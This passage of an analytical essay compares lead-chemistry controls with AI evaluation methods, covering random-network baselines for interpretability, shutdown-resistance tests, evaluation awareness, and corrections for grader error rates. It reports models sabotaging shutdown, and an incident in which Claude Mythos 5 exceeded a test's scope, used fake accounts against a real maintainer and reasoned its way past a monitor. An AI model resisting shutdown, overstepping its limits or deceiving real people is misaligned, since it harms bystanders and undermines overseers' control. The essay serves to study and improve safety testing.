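|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions frozen | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The columns come from two types of autoencoder. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

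Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but the close matches in this table come from the loosest baseline, which is not a clean blank. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the loosest baseline has plenty of room to learn. Baselines with truly frozen parts were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

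One measure did not distinguish trained directions from the stricter blank, which used frozen random directions. When a probe could use only the single best feature for a concept, its accuracy was 0.70 with either set. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match any concept by chance. Some voxels in the dead salmon's brain scan similarly appeared active by chance.

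They also ran the equivalent of a spike, making artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checking how many the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent. A blank could not have revealed this loss. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, so the recovery rates may not apply to real networks.

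Some quality scores are higher for an untrained autoencoder than for a trained one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked several scores during training and found that two of them fell at some common settings. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with two blanks, random activations and an untrained autoencoder. CKNNA, a similarity score, was lower for random activations than for the trained autoencoders, as it should be, but higher for the untrained autoencoder. Testing only the random activations would not have revealed this problem.

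### A real signal in a random network

A positive result on a random network isn't necessarily false. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the language model OLMo 3 could detect changes to its own activations. The model read nine numbered sentences, and the experimenters altered its activations during one of them without changing the text. The model then had to name that sentence. The experimenters also used a probe to try to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt.

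In the network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels to check that the probe's training had not produced this result, and accuracy fell to 11.3 percent. The probe was therefore detecting a real signal, which the experimenters had inserted and the random layers had carried forward to later tokens. When the prompt contained no question, a probe could still find traces of a stronger alteration after 256 further tokens.

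After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3 percent accuracy, but the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1 percent and the model's answers reached 89.6 percent. This improvement shows that the model had learned to report the location. But the information it needed was easy to read from its activations, and some of it was available without any training. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that success on this task need not mean the model can inspect its own reasoning more generally.

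In the version without a question, the trained model gave an unexpectedly high score even on the blank, where the researchers had altered nothing. They could not explain the score, so they drew no conclusion about how training changes the way the signal travels.

### Choosing what to remove

A chemist measuring lead in fish can check for contamination by running the same procedure without the fish. With a network, it is less obvious what to leave out, because the architecture, text, embeddings and layers all contribute to the result.

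| Blank | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | everything learned | text and architecture |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | what the layers learned | knowledge about single words |
| Noise in place of words | the identity of words | trained weights |
| Shuffled labels | the link between activations and labels | the network and the fitting procedure |
| Random direction | the fitting of a probe | the network's activations |
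| Frozen autoencoder parts | some of what the autoencoder learned | the trained network |

The same result can pass one of these tests and fail another. A probe for sentiment should score about 50 percent with shuffled labels, so every layer of BERT would look impressive by comparison, but none did when compared with random networks. Shuffled labels test whether the activations contain usable information about sentiment. The comparison with random networks is needed to test whether training put that information there.

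A random direction is usually a blank that a probe can easily beat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses one to check a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. Random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5 in all six models, compared with 0.7 or more for the probe. This shows that not just any direction would have worked. But the prompts came from two different datasets, so the probe might have picked up a difference in style unrelated to testing. Neither a random direction nor shuffled labels would reveal that. A better check would be to run the probe on test prompts and ordinary prompts written in the same style.

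*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares random directions with shuffled labels in a study of how models explain themselves. Shuffling the labels was the stricter test because the researchers then repeated the entire fitting procedure, so the results included any effect of the procedure itself.

The blank should also include any search for the best result. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for the single number in a model's activations that best separates the words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A number chosen in advance would score about 0.5 by chance. When they repeated the search with random sets of words in Gemma 3 4B, the 95th percentile of the best scores was 0.631. Real concepts averaged 0.877, well above that threshold.

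### Results that survive a random network

Some methods do separate trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Explanation scores could still be high on the random network, so they might not have distinguished it from the trained one.

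Stability is not a complete measure of quality either. An older type of autoencoder had more stable features but reproduced the activations less accurately.

*Perturbation* (2026) reports another method that passes. The method measures how a change made for one item transfers to others. Across seven untrained copies of the language model RoBERTa-large, the patterns of transfer were no more alike than shuffled versions of them (p = 0.72). This comparison only included items with no words in common, which is sensible because random networks can inherit a lot of structure from shared words.

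The test can take a lot of computing time. Randomising a network is almost instant, but researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each random copy. At the 12 hours per autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues report, 100 copies would occupy one graphics processor for 50 days. Repeating the test with probes takes much less computing time.

### When several explanations fit

Testing a method on a random network cannot expose every false explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

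Suppose a researcher switches off B, sees that the output still matches the input, and naturally concludes that A is the mechanism. Another researcher could switch off A and conclude the same about B. Both explanations reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and neither is simpler. A random network might behave quite differently, but that would not help to choose between the two explanations.

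In a different experiment, the researcher sets the input to 0 and forces A to 1, and the output becomes 1. This rules out the explanation that only B matters, since the output would then have stayed at 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters, so the correct account must include both units. In a large network, researchers may not know which units to force, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until an experiment can separate them.

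According to the paper, many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as limiting the power of probes and adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the objection that better methods will fix the failures without a general statistical framework. The paper's argument exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. A striking feature in an autoencoder can still be a good reason to run an experiment, even if a random network would have produced an equally striking one.

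## Safety tests that may prompt the behaviour they report

Researchers can force one unit of a network to a chosen value to distinguish between explanations that fit its ordinary behaviour equally well. Safety testers can similarly change one part of a scenario and check whether the model still misbehaves. They need such checks because their scenarios often pressure the model on purpose. A typical scenario gives the model a task, blocks the obvious way to do it and leaves a forbidden way open. If the model takes the forbidden way, the cause could be a lasting tendency or just the wording of the prompt.

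A test can show that a model disobeyed in a particular scenario even if an awkward sentence in the prompt caused it to disobey, but concluding that the model wants to survive requires evidence that the sentence was not the cause.

### Palisade's shutdown test

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that some models had sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving simple maths problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that the next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

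When Palisade told the models beforehand to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 7 of 100 runs, Codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Without that instruction, o3 resisted in 79 of 100.

Small Wars Journal (2025) cited the 79 percent figure as evidence of "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation". But in those runs Palisade had told o3 to solve the problems and had not told it to accept a shutdown. Adding that second instruction cut the rate from 79 to 7 percent, so the higher figure describes o3's behaviour under one particular prompt. The 7 percent is harder to dismiss, because in those runs o3 disobeyed the instruction to accept a shutdown.

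### Testing whether conflicting instructions were the cause

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about priorities, because the user had asked them both to solve the maths problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. In the team's version of the test, the model had to collect all the problems before submitting any answers. The shutdown notice arrived with the third problem, so a model that accepted the shutdown would never submit an answer.

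They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions:

| Version | Complied at once | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% | (starting point) |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% | whether an instruction helps |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% | whether unclear priorities cause the rest |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% | whether higher stakes bring resistance back |
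| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% | whether resistance depends on an unfinished task |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with at least 500 runs each. A model that never resists in 1,000 independent runs probably has a true resistance rate below about 0.3 percent. For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6 percent.

The last version is the most informative about a survival drive, because a model that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist after finishing the maths. No model resisted at that point, which fits the explanation that models resist shutdown because it interferes with their work.

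The other versions isolate less than they seem to, because the instruction about priorities also told the model to keep requesting the next task. The team had added this because Gemini sometimes made no request at all, apparently treating that as the way to accept the shutdown. Their scoring counted any response except an immediate request as non-compliance, so some of the 16 percent of failures in the second version were attempts to comply. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its 7 percent for o3 is not comparable with DeepMind's 16 percent for Gemini.

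The replacement test had a different weakness. The team raised the stakes only after adding the instruction that produced perfect compliance, so a mild preference for survival might have had no visible effect. Raising the stakes in the second version, where compliance was 84 percent, would have been a more sensitive test.

### A shutdown notice that looked like a puzzle

Gemini's written reasoning suggested another cause. It often included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge, and that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite it. Such speculation appeared in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and in 89 percent of those with one. The team used Gemini itself to classify the reasoning and checked a sample by hand.

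The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of runs:

| | Non-compliant runs | Wondered about a puzzle | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction | 930 | about 307 | about 623 |
| Advance instruction to comply | 160 | about 142 | about 18 |

The advance instruction removed nearly all the non-compliance in runs where the model had not mentioned a puzzle, but only about half in runs where it had. Most of the remaining non-compliance may therefore have come from the scenario looking artificial. But a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of what caused its behaviour, and some of these runs might have gone the same way even if the model had not thought of a puzzle.

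Another control would keep the conflict but remove the threat to the model. For example, researchers could use the notice to warn that the next request will delete the remaining problems but leave the model running. If the model resisted the deletion just as often, it would probably be protecting the task rather than itself.

### Palisade's clearer wording

Palisade also tested clearer instructions in a larger set of runs with 13 models. It varied the wording and placed the instruction in either the user's message or the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. Clearer wording generally reduced resistance, but under some conditions a model still resisted in up to 97 percent of runs. Resistance rates also depended on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation.

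The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found that these prompts worked less well than the team's own. Both sets of prompts ran in the same environment, so the wording must explain at least part of the disagreement.

One of Palisade's findings is hard to explain by unclear priorities alone. Models were less likely to allow a shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user's message, so putting the instruction there should have made the priority clearer. The wording and position of an instruction affect the result, but a tester can't assume that an instruction that looks clearer to a person will work better.

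### Does the explanation make the behaviour harmless?

DeepMind's researchers concluded that the test had too many confounding factors to provide good evidence of a survival drive. They still saw a risk of accidents, because a user cannot foresee every situation where two instructions might conflict. They also did not claim that their own wording would work in other environments.

Some safety researchers think this explanation describes the problem they worry about. An agent can complete almost any task more reliably if nobody switches it off, so it has the same reason to resist under many goals. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate steps. On this view, a model that resists only when a shutdown would stop its work is doing what the theory predicts. A sentence that prevents the behaviour in one scenario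 doesn't remove the reasoning behind it, and developers can't write such a sentence for every scenario.

The reply is that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model adopts whatever goal the prompt contains, a developer can add a general rule that obeying people comes first, but such a rule may fail if training has given the model a goal that persists across prompts. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a general rule, written in ordinary language, would hold in situations that nobody anticipated. Neither set of experiments tested that, because each instruction mentioned shutdown explicitly.

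*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, which Palisade's results support. A stronger claim is that some leading future systems will probably do so unless developers intervene substantially. The strongest is that these systems will resist shutdown even when this leads to an existential catastrophe. The paper also notes that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A high rate of resistance in one model with one prompt is enough to establish the weakest claim but is little evidence for the strongest.

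### Lessons from ape-language research

The shutdown dispute is an example of a more general problem that Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, shortly after Palisade's first report. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and compare research on AI *scheming* with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

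In one of those projects, the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim seemed to produce sentences, but when Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim often copied signs a teacher had just made. Part of what looked like Nim's own language had come from the teacher, much as part of the lead in a tuna sample came from the chemist's knife.

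Summerfield and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the ape research and warn against repeating them:

- Researchers attributed human traits too readily.
- They relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions.
- They lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

The first two are visible in some accounts of the shutdown test. A transcript in which a model sabotages a script is memorable, and "self-preservation" is a natural description of it, but the transcript alone cannot show whether the model would have done the same without the conflict. DeepMind's versions of the test supplied the missing comparisons. A theory would also have helped, by predicting in advance that a survival drive would lead a model to resist shutdown after its task is finished, whereas a drive to complete the task would not.

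A defender of scheming research could answer that its aims differ from those of the ape research. The ape researchers wanted to show that an animal had a certain ability, so help from a teacher undermined the result. Safety testers often want to know whether harmful behaviour is possible at all, and an example that depends on an unusual prompt still counts because users will write unusual prompts too. This is a fair defence of claims about what can happen, but it does not support claims about motives or about how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

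The behaviour can also matter even if the model's intent is unsettled. An agent that destroys a company's records because it misread its instructions causes the same damage as one that meant to. Intent still matters when choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions might prevent the first case but not the second.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Gemini suspected that the shutdown notice was a puzzle, a form of evaluation awareness that appears to have made it less compliant. A model may take less care if it believes nobody real is involved, and the test will then overestimate misbehaviour. But a model that suspects a safety test may also act with unusual care, which would lead to an underestimate.

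Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two beliefs. *Simulation awareness* is the belief that the surroundings are artificial, and *evaluation awareness*, in their study, is the recognition that the purpose is to test alignment (whether the model reliably acts as intended). A model can hold one belief without the other. Hacking exercises, for instance, normally run on artificial networks even when nobody is testing alignment.

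Suppose a model recognises a test in a fraction *a* of runs. If it misbehaves at rate *w* when it recognises the test and *u* when it doesn't, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × u + a × w

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs it does not recognise as tests and never in the runs it does. If it recognises 80 percent of runs, its observed rate of misbehaviour is 2 percent. A successor that recognises 90 percent but is otherwise identical would have an observed rate of 1 percent, even though it would behave no better in a situation it took to be real.

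A model's recognition of a test distorts the result only if it changes how the model behaves. Testers therefore need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, as well as how often it does so.

Developers now publish figures for evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that report a model's tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic investigated transcripts of its automated audits with tools that read a model's internal activations. A judge then scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice.

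| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Under Anthropic's definition, these figures count only cases where awareness of the test shapes a substantive choice. But they don't show whether the choice became safer or more harmful, or how much the rate of misbehaviour changed. Mentioning the test in an answer and refusing a dangerous request would both count. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The judge can also make scoring mistakes, as a leaderboard's grader can.

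To estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, a tester has to change that awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for unspoken awareness in the model's activations and studied the effect of suppressing it. This method keeps the prompt the same, but suppressing some activations might disturb other parts of the model's thinking. Testers therefore also need to suppress random activations to the same degree and see what changes.

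Making the scenario more realistic is a simpler approach. In 2025, UK AISI reported that a more realistic harness substantially reduced how often models considered that they were being tested. But a new harness can alter the task as well as the model's awareness of the test, and if the misbehaviour changes, it may be hard to tell which change caused it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, real people became targets during a UK AISI test, so investigators could ask whether the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network in a capture-the-flag challenge. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and UK AISI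 found no evidence of harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct in the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

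The test had made such conduct easier. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI deliberately gave models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. The instructions for some challenges also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions.

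Those seven runs resemble the shutdown test because a rule prevented the model from completing its task. They are weak evidence of a general disregard for rules. The attack on the maintainer is different, since no instruction directed the model towards that person. The open internet connection made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried it out.

The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the people it was targeting for characters in the exercise. It referred to them as "personas" during the run. If it had good reason to think they were characters, the incident would show only that the test was confusing.

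### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The original described real people as simulated, and they first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then proceeded as follows:

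1. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet.
2. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another model supplying realistic responses to its actions.
3. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm a real person.
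4. They ran each of nine levels of clarification 25 times, which makes 225 continuations for each model.

About four of the 16 clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have reduced the attack rate. The answers show that Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked. During the task, it either failed to draw that conclusion or did not act on it. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation for the replayed attacks, and by extension for the original one.

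The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent, but it is clearly much lower than before. An explicit prohibition worked far better than facts that should have led the model to infer one. In the shutdown test, too, a direct statement of priorities had the largest effect.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Questions are also measuring instruments, and asking about harm may lead a model to think about harm when it otherwise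 would not.

### Errors that all pointed the same way

Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In most of its answers, it cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, although many human programmers use them. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, though 2026 was the actual year. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in those of any other model they tested.

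All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is completing the task. Poor ability is a weak explanation, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

The one-sided errors suggest motivated reasoning, but they may have another source. The maintainer was real, so a model that concluded this had good evidence available and less need for a bad argument. A fairer test would include some scenarios in which the target is simulated and the model has a reason to want it to be real. If the errors then favoured the conclusion that the target was real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

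The term "motivated reasoning" is also open to the criticism that Summerfield and colleagues made of scheming research, because it describes models in terms of a human trait. But here the investigators changed the evidence, compared answers with actions and looked at several models. They also acknowledged that they have only indirect evidence for their explanation, which is that training rewards completing tasks. Their work is closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for than a collection of striking transcripts would be.

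### What the replay inherited

The replay has its own limitation: it started when the attack was already under way. The summary described Mythos 5's earlier work, so models that continued from it were following a plan that another model had made. According to XenoSpectrum, the October analyses found that models which recognised the harm early attacked less, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. The replay is therefore good evidence about whether a model will abandon an attack, but poor evidence about whether it would start one.

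A larger evaluation started models from an earlier point, in 100 simulated hacking challenges that each began with a summary of failed attempts. It measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
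| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5 often continued the attack in the replay but attempted delivery in only 1 percent of these runs. The settings differ in several ways, so the inherited plan may not fully explain the difference, but it would be wrong to treat the replay figures as rates at which models choose to attack. Mythos 5's 60 percent shows that the July incident was not a fluke for that model. However, that figure does not estimate how often the model would attack in ordinary use, because every scenario was a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed.

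Some of the other percentages may understate how far the models would go. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have gone further if the harness had let it continue. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason it gave for stopping short was practical difficulty, not harm, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent could overstate what it would do on the real internet. The investigators left the model out of their main analysis of the replay for this reason, but pointed out that its attacks violated its instructions even within the simulation.

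### Why did the newer models behave better?

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, but UK AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested.

Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. When the investigators asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it said in 45 percent of its answers that it was a test of alignment. The second figure may be higher because Mythos 5 had recognised some tests without mentioning it, or because the question prompted the idea. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often, both during the task and afterwards.

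Even a perfect score is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises most runs as tests. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of 300 runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 runs show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. If it misbehaves in none of them, its true rate of misbehaviour when it thinks the situation is real could still be as high as about 10 percent, compared with 1 percent if all 300 runs had been informative. UK AISI also used each scenario several times, and repeated runs of one scenario give less information than the same number of runs of different scenarios.

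Both explanations could be true, since training could make a model safer and also better at spotting tests. To separate them, testers could suppress the newer models' awareness of being tested in the same scenarios. If the attack rate stayed near zero, better training would be the more likely explanation.

### "It thought it was a simulation"

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting bad behaviour because a model has said that its surroundings are artificial. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated, but they were real people. OpenAI has reported that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. A model that excuses its behaviour in this way during a test might do the same in use.

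Testers are sometimes responsible for the mistake. In separate incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The false statement clearly contaminated the tests, so those incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment than the replay, in which investigators told the model the truth. Claude was still partly responsible, because it tended to ignore or misread evidence that the internet was real.

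Such reasoning also affects what people can learn from a log. Developers use monitoring software to check a model's records, including its written reasoning, for harmful actions. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the September incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The log contains the model's answer to whether the target was simulated, but a reader has to check that answer against evidence the model did not write.

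## What carries over from lead chemistry and what does not

A monitor that overlooks harmful behaviour has what a chemist would call a low yield, and one that flags harmless behaviour has a high blank. Most of Patterson's laboratory practices have some counterpart in AI evaluation, though testers seldom use several together.

| Practice in lead chemistry | Counterpart in AI evaluation | State |
|---|---|---|
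| Blank for the whole procedure | Idle agent, script, random network, or trajectories known to be clean | Exists, but not routine |
| Blank for each source | Changing only the harness, grader or environment | Partial |
| Yield | Fraction of runs graded, or share of correct solutions that pass | Partial |
| Spike | Planted misbehaviour for a grader to find | Partial |
| Isotope dilution | None | Missing |
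| Split sample | Regrading copies of stored trajectories | Exists, and easier than in chemistry |
| Control quantity | A second result that the suspected fault should not affect | Partial, invented case by case |
| Reference material | Trajectories with settled labels, for graders only | Partial for graders, missing for whole evaluations |
| Comparison between laboratories | Joint tests by government institutes | Partial |

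Splitting samples is easier in AI evaluation than in lead chemistry because a tester can copy a trajectory exactly and grade it any number of times. The ComtradeBench team ran all four combinations of harness and grader, whereas the tuna exchange lacked one combination of preparation and analysis. But a copied trajectory still contains anything the harness and scenario introduced while the agent was working, so it can only test the later steps. Similarly, a reference sample of fish that reaches the laboratory already skinned can't be used to test for contamination during skinning.

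Control quantities are harder to find for AI evaluations than for lead measurements. Barium served as a control for tuna, kelp and Peruvian skeletons, but AI testers usually have to think of a new control for each question. For the shutdown test, DeepMind's researchers found one by moving the shutdown to after the maths problems.

Spikes are easier to track in AI evaluation, because the tester has a list of the planted cases. But unlike a lead spike, planted misbehaviour may not resemble the kind that arises naturally. Testers cannot spike a model's abilities, because they cannot add a known amount of programming skill to a model and see how much of it shows up in the score. They can run a correct solution through the grader, but this skips the steps where a harness might hinder the model.

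### Correcting a grader's rate

Suppose a grader checks 10,000 trajectories for sabotage and flags 3.0 percent of them. The tester also gives it 1,000 trajectories known to be clean, of which it flags 2.4 percent, and some with planted sabotage, of which it flags 80 percent. The clean set is the blank and the planted set measures the yield. If θ is the true fraction of sabotaged trajectories, then

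flagged rate = 0.80 × θ + 0.024 × (1 − θ) = 0.776 × θ + 0.024

The tuna calculation had the same form, with a reading of 0.729 × S + 1.106. Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.030 − 0.024) / (0.80 − 0.024) ≈ 0.8 percent

The raw rate is almost four times too high. Dividing it by the yield without subtracting the blank would raise it further, to 3.75 percent.

In the tuna calculation, the true amount of lead is multiplied by the yield, because contamination enters every sample regardless of how much lead it holds. With a grader, only clean trajectories can be false alarms, so the true rate of sabotage is multiplied by the yield minus the blank. If the grader flags 30 percent of clean trajectories and 30 percent of sabotaged ones, this multiplier is zero and no correction can recover the true rate.

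The 0.8 percent is also very uncertain. The blank rests on only 24 flagged trajectories, and by chance that number could easily have been 29, which would leave almost no excess to explain. The standard error of the excess is

√(0.030 × 0.970 / 10,000 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0051

The excess of 0.006 is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. If there were no sabotage, an excess at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

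Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the clean set, so extra work on the blank helps far more here than extra work on the sample. If the tester graded 100,000 test trajectories instead of 10,000, the excess would still be only about 1.2 standard errors. With 10,000 clean trajectories and the original test set, it would be about 2.6.

### The smallest rate a grader can detect

With 1,000 clean trajectories, Currie's convention for detection limits requires the flagged rate to exceed the blank by about 0.8 percentage points before the tester can report sabotage, so an excess of 0.6 does not qualify. The detection limit is a true sabotage rate of about 2.2 percent, so a result of "not detected" would be compatible with sabotage in one trajectory out of fifty.

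With 10,000 clean trajectories, the limit falls to a little under 1 percent, and a tester would detect a true rate of 0.8 percent about six times in seven. Murphy's advice to make the blank smaller also applies to graders. If the grader flagged only 0.6 percent of clean trajectories, a quarter of the earlier rate, 1,000 clean trajectories would be enough to bring the limit down to about 1.1 percent.

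These figures are valid only if the clean trajectories resemble the test trajectories in everything but sabotage. Currie's 1982 review shows how badly this kind of assumption can fail. In collaborative tests for a dioxin, false positives rose from 19 percent for blank standards to over 90 percent for human milk. A blank made from short, simple conversations could similarly understate how often a grader flags long, innocent programming sessions. If the true false-alarm rate for those sessions were 3.0 percent, false alarms would account for the entire estimate of 0.8 percent sabotage. Adding more unrepresentative clean trajectories would make that estimate look more certain without correcting it.

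The planted cases need to be realistic too. If the grader catches 80 percent of them but only 40 percent of natural sabotage, an estimate based on the planted cases would be 0.8 percent when the true rate is 1.6 percent.

### Corrections for model graders

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. They call the yield *sensitivity* and one minus the blank *specificity*. Researchers have recently applied the correction to language models that act as graders.

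*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. Its scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75 percent and too low for models above it. A model that is right 50 percent of the time scores 60 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 84 percent. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

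They also give a formula for the variance of the corrected score, which includes the uncertainty in the human labels used to calibrate the grader, and a way to decide which kind of example to label next. In the sabotage example, if the yield was measured on 100 planted cases, those cases account for less than 1 percent of the variance, so the tester should devote most further labelling to clean trajectories. But the formula covers only chance variation and cannot show whether the planted cases were realistic.

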